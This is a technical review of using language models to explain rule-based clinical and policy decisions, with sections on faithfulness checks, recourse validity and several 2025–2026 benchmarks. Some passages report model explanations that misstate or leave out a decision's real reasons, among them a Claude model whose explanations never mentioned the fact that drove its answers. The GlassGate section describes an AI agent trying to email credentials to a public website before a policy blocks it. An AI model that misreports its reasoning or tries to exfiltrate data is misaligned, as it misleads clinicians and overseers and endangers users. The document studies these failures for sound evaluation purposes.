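For the warfarin order, this evidence favours keeping the written rule. The danger is well known, the facts are usually in coded form, and a missed alert can cause serious harm. Besides searching the notes, a model can flag problems that no rule covers, but the hospital should not let it suppress the warfarin alert. For a vaccine reminder, where a miss does little harm and doctors ignore most alerts anyway, a learned filter is a reasonable choice if staff regularly check a sample of what it removes.

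## How the explanation is written from the rule engine's output

The simplest way to explain a blocked order is to show the doctor the decision trace in English. Early expert systems did much the same, and their developers soon found that users wanted information the rules didn't contain.

### What MYCIN printed

Whenever MYCIN asked a question, the user could type WHY to see what the answer would be used for, or HOW to see what had led to an earlier conclusion. *Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, describes the "history tree" of goals that both commands used. For each goal, the tree listed the questions MYCIN had asked, the rules it had tried and, if a rule had failed, the condition that stopped it. WHY moved up the tree towards the main goal, and HOW moved down towards the evidence.

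In a sample consultation, MYCIN asks whether the patient caught the infection in hospital, and the user types WHY. MYCIN prints the rule it is working on. Under that rule, the laboratory findings, which already fit a family of gut bacteria, are strong evidence (0.8) for that family if the infection began outside the hospital. When the user types WHY again, MYCIN prints the rule that uses the family to identify the organism. When the user asks HOW it established one of the laboratory findings, it prints "You said so" and the number of the question.

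Programmers built every MYCIN rule from a library of 60 standard parts, each with an English template, so the program could translate a new rule into English as soon as someone added it, without anyone writing an explanation by hand.

### Reasons that the rules left out

William Clancey tried to use MYCIN's rules to teach medical students through a tutoring program called GUIDON. One rule said not to prescribe the antibiotic tetracycline to a child under eight. *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System* (Clancey, 1982) explains that the drug settles in growing bones and can permanently blacken the teeth. MYCIN could report that the rule had fired because a patient was six, but it could not explain why age mattered, because the rule did not include that reason.

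Leaving out the reason for a rule matters most when the rule fits the patient badly. Clancey points out that experts can break a rule in an unusual case because they know its purpose. A doctor who knows that the age limit is there to prevent stained teeth might accept that harm for a child with a deadly infection and no better drug. The doctor couldn't make that judgment from the age limit alone.

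Some conditions in MYCIN's rules had no medical meaning. One rule checked that the patient was over 17 before considering alcoholism, because its author assumed that children are not alcoholics. MYCIN also tried the rules for each goal in numerical order, so the true reason it considered something first was often the rule's number.

Adding reasons to an explanation means deciding where to stop, since a full account of the tetracycline rule soon reaches the theory of chemical bonds. When Clancey asked physicians to justify rules they followed, they often could not, or answered slowly and tentatively. *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"* (Clancey, 1993) later described such justifications as after-the-fact accounts of why someone wrote a rule. They help people interpret and improve the rule, but they don't prove it correct.

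William Swartout wanted a program to keep its reasons from the start. His test case was a program that advised on doses of digitalis, a heart drug that becomes poisonous slightly above the right dose. The old version translated its code into English. It described the calcium check partly as setting "the factor of reduction due to hypercalcemia to 0.75". This was accurate, but a doctor would have to guess that the program was about to lower the dose, and would not learn why calcium mattered.

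Swartout (1983), in *XPLAIN*, describes a system that writes the adviser itself and keeps a record of how it did so:

1. Developers enter medical facts. For example, low potassium, high calcium and digitalis all make parts of the heart more likely to set their own rhythm, which can be fatal.
2. They also enter general principles, such as "if a finding makes a drug's dangerous effect worse, and the patient has that finding, reduce the dose".
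3. The software matches the principle with the facts and writes one check for potassium and another for calcium.
4. It stores each match, and later uses it to explain the check.

When a user asks why the new adviser needs a potassium level, it can explain that low potassium can lead to a dangerous heart rhythm, which calls for a smaller dose. If the user then asks about calcium, it gives a shorter answer that refers back to potassium. This approach requires developers to write down the medical facts as well as the rules. An error in those facts would produce both a wrong rule and an explanation that justifies it.

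Even Swartout's XPLAIN could not help users who did not understand its questions. In informal trials in 1979, medical students and fellows asked how the old adviser calculated things, why its actions made sense, and what its questions meant. One user, for example, did not know whether kidney function that was abnormal but unchanging counted as "stable".

In *Reconstructive expert system explanation*, Wick and Thompson (1992) argued that a good explanation may need to depart from the program's own line of reasoning. They considered existing explanations far more suitable for the engineers who maintain a system than for its users, because those explanations were little more than traces of the program's reasoning. In their view, an explanation for users often has to reorganise that reasoning substantially and add information from outside it.

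Kühn and Birk applied this idea to manufacturing in *Reconstructive Integrated Explanation of Lathe Production Plans*. Their tool ignores the trace and constructs lines of reasoning that could justify the parts of a plan the user asks about. This may help a machinist who wants to know whether the plan is sensible, but it could mislead an engineer looking for a faulty rule, because the justification may be sound even if the planner reached its result another way.

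An explanation can justify a rule well and still misreport what the engine did. An exact trace of the engine's steps can also leave the rule unjustified. For example, "takes_warfarin = yes" fully accounts for the block on the antibiotic, but it doesn't mention the risk of bleeding. The software has to get that reason from somewhere else, such as a sentence that a pharmacist stores with the rule or, in MedDEx, the text of the guideline.

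### Three ways to explain one trace

In the earlier trace for a patient on warfarin, the warfarin rule fired on an entry in the medication table. The kidney rule did not fire, because the clearance was 48 and the limit was 15. The allergy rule stayed undecided.

The simplest method is a fixed template. For each rule, someone writes a sentence with gaps, and the software fills them from the trace:

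```
[order] blocked: the patient takes warfarin (source: [source]).
Still unknown: [undecided facts].
```

Another method gives the trace to a language model and asks it to reword it. The prompt might contain:

```
Task      Explain this decision to the doctor in at most three sentences.
          Use only the material below. Mention every rule that fired
          and every rule left undecided.
Trace     [the engine's full trace]
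Reason    The antibiotic strengthens warfarin's effect, so the patient
          may bleed. (stored with the warfarin rule)
```

A developer who has no access to the trace might give the model only the case and the result:

```
Task      Explain to the doctor why the system blocked this order.
Patient   takes warfarin; creatinine clearance 48; [rest of the record]
Order     trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole
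Decision  BLOCK
```

The last prompt invites a guess. A clearance of 48 is below normal, and doctors do worry about this antibiotic in patients with weak kidneys, so the model could easily write that the system blocked the order "because of warfarin and reduced kidney function". That would be reasonable medicine but a false account of the decision, since the kidney rule did not fire. Each method has its own typical errors:

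| Method | What it could add | What it could drop | What it could distort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Template | Nothing beyond its stored wording | Any detail without a gap in the sentence | The rule's meaning, if someone edits the rule and forgets the template |
| Model with the trace | Advice or medical claims from its training | The unknown allergy | "Kidney rule not fired" becomes "normal kidneys" |
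| Model without the trace | Reasons that no rule used | The rule that actually fired | A fact in the record becomes a cause of the decision |

Templates can also produce explanations that are true but unhelpful. *Explainability-Driven Quality Assessment for Rule-Based Systems* (Seneviratne, Capuzzo and Van Woensel, 2025) describes a rule engine that refuses a loan because the applicant's monthly debts are 40% of income. The full trace includes both rules involved and the calculation, $2,000 divided by $5,000. In the simplified text, the applicant is not eligible because the applicant "has Type: Person" and a ratio of 0.4. Being a person is one of the rule's conditions, but the text omits the 35% limit, which the applicant would most want to know.

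A person could fix that template in a minute. For three rules about one antibiotic, a hospital can write good templates and have a pharmacist approve every sentence, so a language model would add little except smoother wording. Templates become harder to maintain when many rules fire in different combinations or when readers need different levels of detail.

### A test with formal rules

In *Explaining Process, Instrument and Data-Path Causes in Plain Language*, Klymenko (2026) tested the method in which a language model rewords the engine's output, applying it to industrial monitoring. When a simulated tank level or temperature departs from its expected value, fixed statistical detectors classify the cause as a change in the process, an instrument failure, data corruption in transit or "undetermined". The language model then explains this result to the operator.

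The prompt contains the task, the decision, the evidence and eight permitted follow-up checks, two for each cause. The model must return a cause, an explanation and one of the checks. Before the operator sees the text, software applies six rules:

1. The reply has the required format.
2. It names the cause that the detectors decided on.
3. Every number in the explanation appears in the evidence, apart from rounding.
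4. The recommended check belongs to that cause.
5. No sentence asserts a different cause, according to a list of phrases.
6. The explanation has at most 80 words.

For the third rule, a number x written with d decimals passes if the evidence contains some number a with

|x − a| ≤ ½ · 10⁻ᵈ.

If the evidence gives 7.43, the model may write 7.4 but not 7.5, because the rule allows a difference of at most 0.05. If a reply breaks any of the six rules, the software shows a fixed template instead.

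Klymenko ran four small open models, with 3 to 32 billion parameters, on 260 incidents. One model ran twice, using a different software library each time, for a total of 1,300 explanations. Of these, 1,296 passed, and the other four lacked a closing bracket.

The rules check much less than a reader might assume, so Klymenko also rated 50 of the accepted texts by hand. Of these, 46 were faithful to the evidence and five contained an unsupported claim. All four unfaithful texts came from Qwen2.5 7B, and three of them described growing sensor noise as a constant offset. With four failures in 50, the true rate of unfaithful texts could plausibly be from about 2% to 19%, and Klymenko was the only rater.

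Two other texts misreported the 40 seconds between the first alarm and the decision as the time a sensor had been stuck. They passed the number rule because 40 appears in the evidence. In the warfarin case, a model could likewise write that the kidney limit is 48, and the software would accept it.

Many accepted texts also told the operator almost nothing about the incident, because a definition of the cause can pass every rule. The smallest model cited a measurement in only 14% of its explanations and mostly repeated the definition. The largest cited one in 65%, but typically took 15 seconds per explanation instead of a quarter of a second.

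The detectors were wrong in 26 of the 260 incidents, and every accepted explanation of those incidents stated the wrong cause, because the design doesn't let the models change the decision. So a fluent explanation isn't evidence that the decision is right. Letting the models decide would have been worse, since given the same evidence without the verdict, they found the true cause in 47% to 59% of incidents, compared with 90% for the detectors.

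The wording was not fully repeatable either. Klymenko set the models to always choose the most likely next word, but changing only the library used to connect to Qwen2.5 7B still changed the text in 54 of the 260 incidents. A hospital that needs to know what a doctor read will have to store the text as well as the trace.

### Unfamiliar rules and texts with no rules behind them

Klymenko's models received short, clear lines of evidence. In *Rule2Text*, Shirvani-Mahdavi, Wingfield and colleagues (2025) gave models harder material, but it was general rules rather than decisions about particular cases. Software had extracted thousands of rules from Freebase, a large database of facts. A typical rule might be that a mother's husband is probably the child's father. Writing a template for each rule was impractical, and many of the labels were cryptic strings that joined several database names.

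Three people compared 100 explanations with the underlying rules and scored each explanation's correctness from 1 to 5. GPT-3.5 Turbo averaged 3.94 with a plain prompt and 4.21 when the prompt also specified the type of thing each variable stood for, such as an event. With step-by-step instructions and worked examples added, it averaged 4.28 and Gemini 2.0 Flash averaged 4.67. All of these models are now old. Scores were generally lower for longer rules and for those with joined labels, so a hospital should call a drug "amiodarone" rather than "drug number 40" in the rules it gives a model.

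With the plain prompt, the average explanation left out 0.16 of the entities and relations in its rule and invented 0.31. Describing the variables improved the overall score but slightly increased the number of inventions. Schwethelm and colleagues found the opposite pattern in fact extraction, with far more omissions than inventions. Asking for an explanation probably makes a model more likely to elaborate. Shirvani-Mahdavi and colleagues stopped counting inventions before they tested the better models, so those models' higher scores don't show whether they invented less.

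Gemini occasionally added a note that a rule was probably flawed. The people who maintain the rules might welcome such a note, but a doctor reading it under an alert could not tell whether it came from the hospital or the model.

Several clinical systems that seem to use the same design have no rules behind their explanations. *HepDecide* (Tokatlı, 2026) describes a liver-disease prototype in which a learned model estimates the risk and a method called SHAP estimates how much each blood test contributed to the result. A language model then writes a report from these contributions and passages from guidelines. Tokatlı claims no results for the quality of the text, because the records of that evaluation were not kept. For cirrhosis, the learned model ranked patients less accurately than FIB-4, a simple written score (0.81 against 0.92), although the test included only five patients with cirrhosis.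 Software could explain a FIB-4 score exactly by showing the calculation.

Chandrasekaran, Zikos and colleagues (2026), in *NEURON*, use similar shares to explain predictions of death from heart failure. Their written explanations scored 0.807 on measures meant to reflect human judgement, compared with 0.558 for the SHAP output alone. In *Explainable artificial intelligence for postoperative analgesia risk stratification and clinical decision support* (Wang, Jian and Wu, 2026), software shuffles one fact about a surgical patient and records how much the predicted risk of poor pain control changes. A language model then describes the results in words.

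A checker can compare such a text with the shares, but the shares only summarise how a learned model responds to its inputs and do not list conditions that had to hold for the result. High ratings for these texts are therefore weak evidence about explanations of rule-based decisions, which have a complete record of the reasoning.

### Checking the text before the doctor sees it

One way to catch errors is to break the text into claims and compare each with the trace. *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (He and Martens, 2026) does this for explanations of a learned predictor, but the method would also suit a rule engine. A language model reads the finished text and fills in a table listing the facts the text mentions, their order of importance, whether each raised or lowered the prediction, and any values given. Ordinary code compares this table with the one the text was written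 from, and the writing model corrects the mismatches.

With Claude Sonnet 4.5, three rounds of correction cut the number of unfaithful texts by 90%. The same kind of comparison guides the corrections and decides when a text is good enough, so errors that it cannot see may remain. For the warfarin block, the result might look like this:

```
claim in the text               trace          result
warfarin rule fired             fired          accept
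kidney rule fired               not fired      reject
```

This check depends on the model that extracts the claims. If the model misses the phrase about the kidneys, the code has nothing to reject. The table also needs a column for each kind of claim, and it has none for a sentence such as "another antibiotic would be safe". He and Martens don't count it as an error when a text leaves out a value, which is sensible for style but would let the explanation omit the unknown allergy.

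*Neuro-Symbolic Verification of LLM Outputs for Data-Sensitive Domains* (Sigloch and Benzmüller, 2026) uses different checks for different kinds of content in reports on damaged medical devices. Code compares dates and identifiers exactly. It accepts "03.11.2024" for "2024-11-03" but catches a device number that ends in the letter O instead of a zero. For free text, the software measures how similar each statement is in meaning to the source. The checks detected over 83% of invented details such as dates and numbers, and 72% of other fabrications. Similarity is a risky test for rules, because "the kidney rule fired" and "the kidney rule did not fire" are similar sentences with opposite meanings.

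An entailment test addresses that weakness by checking whether a statement follows from the source. A learned model takes the trace and one sentence of the explanation, and classifies the sentence as supported, contradicted or neither. It can recognise a paraphrase that exact matching would reject, but it can also be wrong, as can a language model that grades the whole text. A strict test may also reject useful background. The trace contains nothing about bleeding, so the test would remove the medical reason unless the checker also receives the sentence stored with the rule.

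A logic solver, a program that works out whether a set of statements can all be true together, gives a firmer answer. Let T be the rules and the trace in logical form, and c a claim from the explanation. The claim follows if

T ∧ ¬c

is impossible, meaning that the trace cannot be true while the claim is false. Suppose the text says that the order would go through if the patient stopped warfarin. The solver can change that fact and apply the rules again. Under the version of the rules that asks about unknown allergies, the result is ASK instead of ALLOW, so the claim is false.

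The solver's answer is reliable only if the English is translated correctly into logic, and that translation usually requires another language model. "Warfarin may be a problem here", for example, could mean that the rule fired or that the system has no confirmation that the patient takes the drug. A wrong translation can still be valid logic, just as an extracted fact can have the right type but the wrong value. The translation must also separate facts from reasons. The clearance is 48 and the engine blocked the order, but "blocked because the clearance is 48" is false. The solver can detect this error only if T records which rules fired.

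All of these checks start from statements in the text, so they cannot detect a missing reason. To find omissions, developers can add code that goes through the trace and requires the text to mention every rule that fired or remained undecided. For the warfarin order, this would catch a text that leaves out the allergy.

When the model's text fails the checks, the software can show a template instead, as Klymenko's system does. That system also used the template whenever the model's server failed, after a wait of up to 10.3 seconds in the tests. That is a long wait for a doctor in the middle of an order, so a hospital would do better to show the template at once and add the model's text only after it passes the checks.

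## Whether the explanation matches the rules

Suppose a patient takes warfarin, has a creatinine clearance of 12 and has a recorded sulfonamide allergy. All three of the hospital's rules for trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole fire, and the engine blocks the order. The patient is also 81, but no rule mentions age. A checker can ask four questions about the text that a language model writes for the doctor:

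1. Is the stated reason true of this patient?
2. Did it make a rule fire?
3. Does the text give every reason it is required to give?
4. Could changing the facts it cites let the order through?

An explanation can pass some of these tests and fail others:

| Reason given for the block | True? | Fired? | All reasons given? | Could change the result? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes, which the patient does not have | no | no | no | no |
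| Age | yes | no | no | no |
| Warfarin | yes | yes | no | no |
| Warfarin, kidney function and allergy | yes | yes | yes | yes |

The first two questions concern faithfulness, the agreement between an explanation and what produced the decision. The third concerns completeness, and the fourth concerns recourse validity. A checker that stops after the second question would accept "blocked because of warfarin" even if the order would still be blocked after the doctor stopped the warfarin.

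### Known rules and unknown reasoning

These questions have exact answers because the rules are written down. Software can compare a stated reason with the patient's record and the trace, and it can rerun the engine with changed facts. The weak point is reading the explanation, because a language model usually has to list the facts cited in it and can make mistakes.

When a language model makes the decision itself, there is no trace to compare its explanation with. *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes how convincing such an explanation sounds from how well it reflects the model's actual reasoning. The paper argues that current tests can't reliably measure how well an explanation reflects that reasoning. Many tests involve deleting the words an explanation cites and checking whether the answer changes. But a model may change its answer because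 of a missing comma, or between two runs on the same text. It may also keep its answer after the deletion because it relies on what it learned in training.

Such tests can still expose clear failures. *Walk the Talk?* (2025) describes a medical exam question where the patient's mental status on arrival affected an older Claude model's answers about three times as much as any other fact. The model's explanations never mentioned it, though they always mentioned the vital signs, which had much less effect on its answers.

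*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports more encouraging results. A second model predicted how the first would answer a variation of a question, such as one about the same heart patient at a different age. Its predictions were more accurate when it could read the first model's explanation. Explanations from other models that had given the same answer helped less, even when those models were stronger. A model's explanation therefore contains information about its own decisions, but a doctor can't tell whether it is right about a particular patient, whereas the doctor's software can check a rule engine's explanation.

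### A true reason that leaves the person refused

Arunkumar (2026), in *Right Reason, Wrong Advice*, describes a family applying for US public housing. The family's net assets exceed the $100,000 limit, and it owns a suitable home. Either fact is enough for a refusal. Gemma-4-12B, a small open model, received the rules and the application and wrote that the family had too many assets. This was true, and the rule it cited had fired. But if the family brings its assets under the limit and reapplies, the agency will refuse it again because of the home.

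Arunkumar calls an explanation recourse-valid if changing the facts it cites could change the decision, while the person still asks for the same thing. Let D be the decision, x the facts of the case, and Δ the cited facts, leaving out those that describe the request itself. The explanation is recourse-valid if

D(y) = ALLOW for some y that differs from x only in Δ.

Here, a reason is a set of facts that forces a refusal of the request whatever the other facts are, and that would no longer do so if any fact were removed from it. The housing case has two reasons, the assets and the home. An explanation is recourse-valid exactly when it cites at least one fact from every reason.

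If the explanation entirely omits a reason for the refusal, changing the facts it cites doesn't change any of the facts behind that reason, so the reason still forces a refusal.

Now suppose the explanation cites at least one fact from each reason. If the uncited facts, which stay the same, could still force a refusal, removing the unnecessary ones one by one would leave a reason made up only of uncited facts. That contradicts the assumption. So the uncited facts don't force a refusal, and some change to the cited facts leads to approval.

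Logicians have long known this result, and Arunkumar claims no new theory. It is useful because it predicts from the rules alone when a correct explanation will fail. For the blocked antibiotic, each of the three reasons consists of a single fact:

```
cited and changed                  left unchanged           result
warfarin                           clearance 12, allergy    BLOCK
warfarin, clearance                allergy                  BLOCK
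warfarin, clearance, allergy       no complete reason       can be ALLOW
```

An explanation can also be recourse-valid but incomplete. Suppose the hospital had two different rules, one blocking the drug for patients on warfarin and the other for patients over 80, each unless a specialist approves it. If an 85-year-old on warfarin has no approval, an explanation that mentions only the warfarin and the missing approval is incomplete because it omits the patient's age. It is still recourse-valid because an approval would lift both blocks. In Arunkumar's tests, 23% of the recourse-valid explanations were incomplete.

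### Why the measure fits medicine badly

The measure treats the request as fixed. That makes sense for a student who wants a particular grant, but a doctor who orders an antibiotic mainly wants to treat an infection, and the most useful change is often a different drug. For the patient whose order was blocked for three reasons, "this drug is dangerous with warfarin, so choose another antibiotic" fails the test, although it may be good advice. If only the warfarin rule had fired, an explanation that named warfarin would pass because stopping the warfarin would lift the block, even though stopping it could cause a blood clot.

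Letting the drug vary doesn't solve the problem. All three rules apply only to trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, so the order would become part of every reason. Any explanation that cited the order would then pass, because the rules would not block an order for another drug, even one that does nothing for the infection. Arunkumar found the same effect in a set of rules for software containers. Those rules apply only to new requests, so changing a request to an update would get around all of them.

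A medical version would have to keep the goal of treating this infection fixed, allow only drugs that can treat it, and run the hospital's rules on each alternative. Complete explanations would still matter, because a doctor who is told only about the warfarin interaction might switch to nitrofurantoin, an antibiotic for urinary infections that interacts little with warfarin but is unsuitable for patients with severe kidney impairment.

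People also can't change some facts. Nobody can raise a patient's clearance from 12 to 48 on request, and an allergy entry should change only if it is wrong. Arunkumar's stricter version of the measure also treats facts such as age and citizenship as unchangeable. Under that version, among refusals with several reasons, no permitted change would help in 45% of food-assistance cases, 70% of student-aid cases and 86% of housing cases. An honest explanation would tell these applicants that nothing they can do will change the result. The study did not measure whether models do that.

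### What twenty models wrote

Arunkumar adapted seven published sets of rules. Two control access to documents and code, two control which software containers may run, and three cover US food assistance, public housing and student aid. Each has between 576 and 5,376 combinations of facts, few enough for a program to check all of them. The test works like this:

1. A program finds every reason for a refusal.
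2. A language model receives the request, the decision and the rules, and explains the refusal. The standard prompt asks for two to four sentences for an audit log.
3. Another model, Qwen3-14B, lists the facts that the text presents as reasons.
4. The program checks whether changing those facts could lead to approval.

In six of the seven rule sets, 95% to 100% of refusals with several reasons could not be reversed by addressing only one of them. The exception was a set of access rules whose reasons for refusal depend on a common fact. These percentages count every combination of facts equally, so they don't show how many real applicants are refused for several reasons.

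Arunkumar then sampled 420 refusals. Before the request was held fixed, half of them had one reason and half had several. Twenty models wrote 141,750 explanations of these refusals under various prompts, answering each prompt five times. The larger models explained only the refusals with several reasons.

On those refusals, the five frontier models, the strongest commercial ones, gave recourse-valid explanations 92% to 99% of the time. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol both reached 99%. Open models with 27 to 32 billion parameters ranged from 44% to 97%, and those with 8 to 21 billion from 23% to 70%. The averages fell as the number of reasons grew:

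| Reasons for the refusal | Small open models | Small open models asked for every rule | Open models with reasoning on | Frontier models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 59% | 90% | 97% | 99% |
| 3 | 33% | 71% | 92% | 98% |
| 4 or more | 12% | 43% | 76% | 84% |

The bottom row covers only 34 refusals, where a successful change involves 4.5 facts on average. The frontier models ran at low reasoning effort, except Claude Haiku 4.5, which ran at its default setting. At high effort, scores on these cases rose from 76% to 93% for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and to 88% for GPT-6 Luna, but only to 78% for Haiku. An antibiotic will seldom be blocked for four separate reasons, so the first two rows are probably more relevant to a hospital.

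Small models tended to describe one reason thoroughly instead of mentioning something from each. All 11 did worse than a program that picked the same number of facts at random from those that belonged to at least one reason.

The results depend on Qwen3-14B reading the explanations correctly. Arunkumar labelled 200 of them by hand and agreed with the automatic verdict on 95%. In most of the disagreements, the automatic verdict was too favourable.

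#### Correct reasons do not predict useful ones

Arunkumar also tested whether ordinary correctness checks would find the explanations that fail. The test uses AUROC, the chance that a score ranks a randomly chosen recourse-valid explanation above a randomly chosen one that isn't recourse-valid. An AUROC of 50% is no better than a coin toss, and 100% is perfect.

One check tested whether the explanation named a reason from the trace. It scored 93% for small models on refusals with a single reason, where recourse requires only naming the right reason. On refusals with several reasons, it scored 49% across all models. Of the 17,859 explanations that gave at least one complete, correct reason, 37% would have left the person refused even if they acted on the explanation.

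Explanations that fully stated one reason were recourse-valid 49% of the time, almost the same as those that fully stated none (48%). This is possible because a reason can consist of several facts, so an explanation may mention one fact from each reason without fully stating any reason.

#### The rules in the prompt

The open model Gemma-4-31B scored 97% when it could read the rules, matching the frontier models. When it received only the request and the decision, its score fell to 58% overall and from 100% to 15% on public housing. A developer who asks a model to explain a decision without showing it the rules can therefore lose most of the benefit of choosing a good model.

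Small models responded less predictably. Without the rules, some gave recourse less often and others more often, perhaps because they listed more facts. But all the small models tested this way named reasons from the trace less often, by 11 to 30 percentage points.

### Giving the model every reason

Arunkumar tried several prompts on three small models, again for refusals with several reasons. The recourse-valid shares were:

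| What the prompt added or asked for | Qwen3-14B | Gemma-3-12B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard explanation | 40% | 23% | 31% |
| What the person should change | 34% | 25% | 29% |
| Every rule behind the refusal | 79% | 84% | 55% |
| The smallest change that would work | 90% | 79% | 58% |
| A computed list of every reason | 98% | 99.7% | 87% |

Asking the models what to change hardly helped, because they still had to work out the combined effect of the rules. Asking for every rule raised the scores of all 14 open models that started below 90%, by 14 to 61 points. The frontier models had little room to improve and gained at most 5 points.

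The best results came from computing the reasons first and putting them in the prompt. A hybrid system can do this easily because it has the rules. The model then only has to turn the list of reasons into readable sentences, which even an 8-billion-parameter model did fairly well.

An explanation that cites every fact in the record passes the recourse test whenever any change can help, so Arunkumar also measured how many of the cited facts belonged to a reason. When asked for every rule, the small models cited an average of 4.6 facts instead of 3.3, and for ten of the 11 models a larger share of the cited facts was irrelevant.

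Because a short audit note may not be meant as advice, Arunkumar also asked 13 models to write an explanation of any length for the person whose request had failed. Nine of the 11 small models improved, and the average small model gained 14 points, but ten still did worse than when asked for every rule. Most of the gain seems to come from the extra length, because in a test with three models, addressing the person without lifting the sentence limit made almost no difference.

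#### Following the advice as written

Recourse validity is a lenient test because it requires only that some change to the cited facts would alter the decision, whether or not the explanation proposes that change. An explanation that mentions the patient's warfarin, clearance and allergy passes even if it recommends only stopping the warfarin.

Arunkumar also ran the proposed changes, exactly as the models wrote them, through the rules. Three small models were asked what the person should change, and 81% to 86% of their answers proposed something specific. Only 17% to 21% of all answers proposed changes that led to approval, although 25% to 34% counted as recourse-valid. The proposed changes led to approval for about 60% of the recourse-valid answers and at most 2% of the others.

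Explanations addressed to the person did not close this gap. Across the 13 models, which included Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-6 Luna, the advice worked as written in 8% to 56% of cases, while recourse validity ranged from 37% to 95%. Nobody checked by hand whether the software had read the proposed changes correctly, so these figures are less certain than the others.

### GlassGate: finding the reason without seeing the rules

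Some explainers have no access to the rules, for instance because a vendor keeps them secret. Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Procedure without Judgment*, studied this problem with GlassGate, an artificial policy that determines whether an AI agent may use a tool such as email. Each decision depends on ten facts, which can combine in 124,416 ways, and the policy applies the first of its nine rules that matches them.

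In one case, an agent tries to email credentials and personal data to a public website. Its stated intent is destructive, the session is unauthenticated, and the agent has two earlier violations. GlassGate blocks the request based only on the tool, the destination and the credentials.

The explainer receives the request and the decision and has 30 turns to find such a set. In each turn, it can change some facts and get the new decision, or check whether a set of facts forces the original one. It passes only if its final set forces the original decision and contains no unnecessary fact.

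Given ten facts that force a decision, a simple program can always find a set that still forces it and from which no fact can be removed, using only ten checks. It starts with all ten facts, drops each in turn, and checks whether the remaining facts still force the decision. If they don't, it puts the fact back before trying the next one.

The language models did worse. On 120 cases, Claude Haiku 4.5 found an exact reason 58% of the time, Claude Sonnet 5 50% and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite 16%. Adding a sentence that told them to remove unnecessary facts raised Haiku to 75% and Flash-Lite to 43%. Sonnet's score is misleading because it wrote prose instead of the required format in 55 cases and received no credit for them. It was right in 92% of the others. Claude Opus 5 was right in all 21 cases it attempted, but it declined the rest, and those 21 were easier than average.

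Arunkumar and colleagues also trained a model with 4 billion parameters to imitate the simple program. It reached 92% on GlassGate but only 48% on three policies it had not seen. Its answers on those policies were still sufficient 94% of the time, so it had mostly stopped removing unnecessary facts. Haiku, with the extra sentence, was right in all 47 cases from those policies that both models were tested on.

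A developer who can query the engine this way should therefore run the simple program and use a language model to word the result. The program needs a reliable way to test whether a set is sufficient. This is easy when a computer can try every combination, but harder for a large clinical system.

#### When the trace contains only one reason

Like the decision graph described earlier, GlassGate stops once it has an answer, so its trace would contain only one rule even if four would have blocked the request. An explanation could match that trace and still leave out three reasons. For the antibiotic, the engine should keep testing the other rules after the warfarin rule fires and record the results.

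In a separate test, Arunkumar showed models the GlassGate rules and asked them to explain 100 blocks that each had several reasons. Haiku gave a complete, valid reason in 99% of its explanations, but only 75% were recourse-valid. When Arunkumar told Haiku that the order of the rules did not matter and asked for every rule that applied, 100% of its explanations were recourse-valid.

Reversing the order of the rules in the prompt raised Haiku's recourse validity from 71% to 87% without changing any decision. Some smaller models also favoured dramatic reasons, such as writing to an unknown website, over simpler ones. A model's explanation of the antibiotic block might likewise mention the allergy but omit the kidney limit, though nobody has tested this.

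### RGDT-Bench: right answers with missing grounds

The models in Arunkumar's tests explained decisions that a program had already made. In *RGDT-Bench* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026), each model received rules and case facts, made the decision itself and wrote out its reasoning. The cases cover policy questions, contracts, administrative rules and basketball transactions.

In one example, an insurer should reject a claim because the policy doesn't cover it. The customer also missed the deadline but had a valid waiver. One response rejects the claim because of the missed deadline, while another notes the waiver and rejects the claim for lack of coverage. Both reach the right answer, but the first gives the wrong reason.

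A language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, extracted the claims from each response, and ordinary code compared them with reference answers. A response counted as complete only if it passed five checks:

- It used the required rules.
- It judged every required condition correctly.
- It supported those judgements with evidence.
- It combined them properly.
- It reached the right decision.

Six open models produced 86,784 responses, and on average 40.2% of their correct answers had incomplete grounds. The rate ranged from 24.8% for Qwen3.5-27B to 76.7% for an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, and the larger model in each family did better. Three legal professionals reviewed a sample of 720 responses, and their combined verdict agreed with the automatic one 87% of the time.

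In RGDT-Bench, the language model also makes the decision, so the 40.2% is not an error rate for hybrid systems. A missing ground may mean that the model never considered a condition, or that it considered the condition but didn't write it down. In a hybrid system, the engine has already tested the conditions, and developers can give the results to the model. Zhao and colleagues also scored the models' working notes, not explanations written for a reader.

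A response marked "incomplete" can still be correct. If a claim must meet three conditions and fails the first, a response can correctly reject it without discussing the other two, but the benchmark counts that response as incomplete if the reference requires all three. Similarly, "blocked because of warfarin" is enough to justify blocking the antibiotic, but the doctor needs the other two reasons.

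When Zhao and colleagues explicitly asked for every condition, rule and piece of evidence, the share of incomplete answers fell by only 2.0 percentage points in free text and 1.3 in a structured format. Arunkumar's similar request helped much more, probably because those models already had the decision and the test only measured which facts they cited. In RGDT-Bench, a model also had to judge each condition correctly and support it.

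### Language models as judges of explanations

Since people can't read thousands of explanations, developers often ask another language model to grade them. The result depends heavily on the question. Arunkumar gave three judges the rules, the case and an explanation, and asked each for ratings from 1 to 5. The AUROC figures show how well each rating separated recourse-valid explanations from the others:

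| Judge | "Are the reasons true?" | "Would changing these facts get the request allowed?" |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 62% | 97% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 57% | 92% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 56% | 67% |

When asked about truth, the judges gave 84% to 89% of explanations a 4 or 5, which is understandable because most of the explanations did give true reasons. The question about the outcome made the judges consider what the text had left out. Even with that question, Qwen3.8-27B was a poor judge, and a developer with only its ratings would not have known. Arunkumar could identify the good judges because the program had computed the correct answers.

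Judges had much more trouble assessing completeness in RGDT-Bench. Zhao and colleagues tested 15 language models and three specialised scoring models as judges, without showing them the reference answers. Among responses with the right decision, the best judge, a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, separated complete from incomplete grounds with an AUROC of only 57.3%. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 56.0%.

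GPT-6.1 Sol did better, at 70.5%, when the test included wrong decisions. But a wrong decision automatically counts as incomplete, so a judge can get much of that score by spotting wrong decisions. In a hybrid system the rules make the decision, so the harder test, which includes only correct decisions, is closer to what a judge would have to do.

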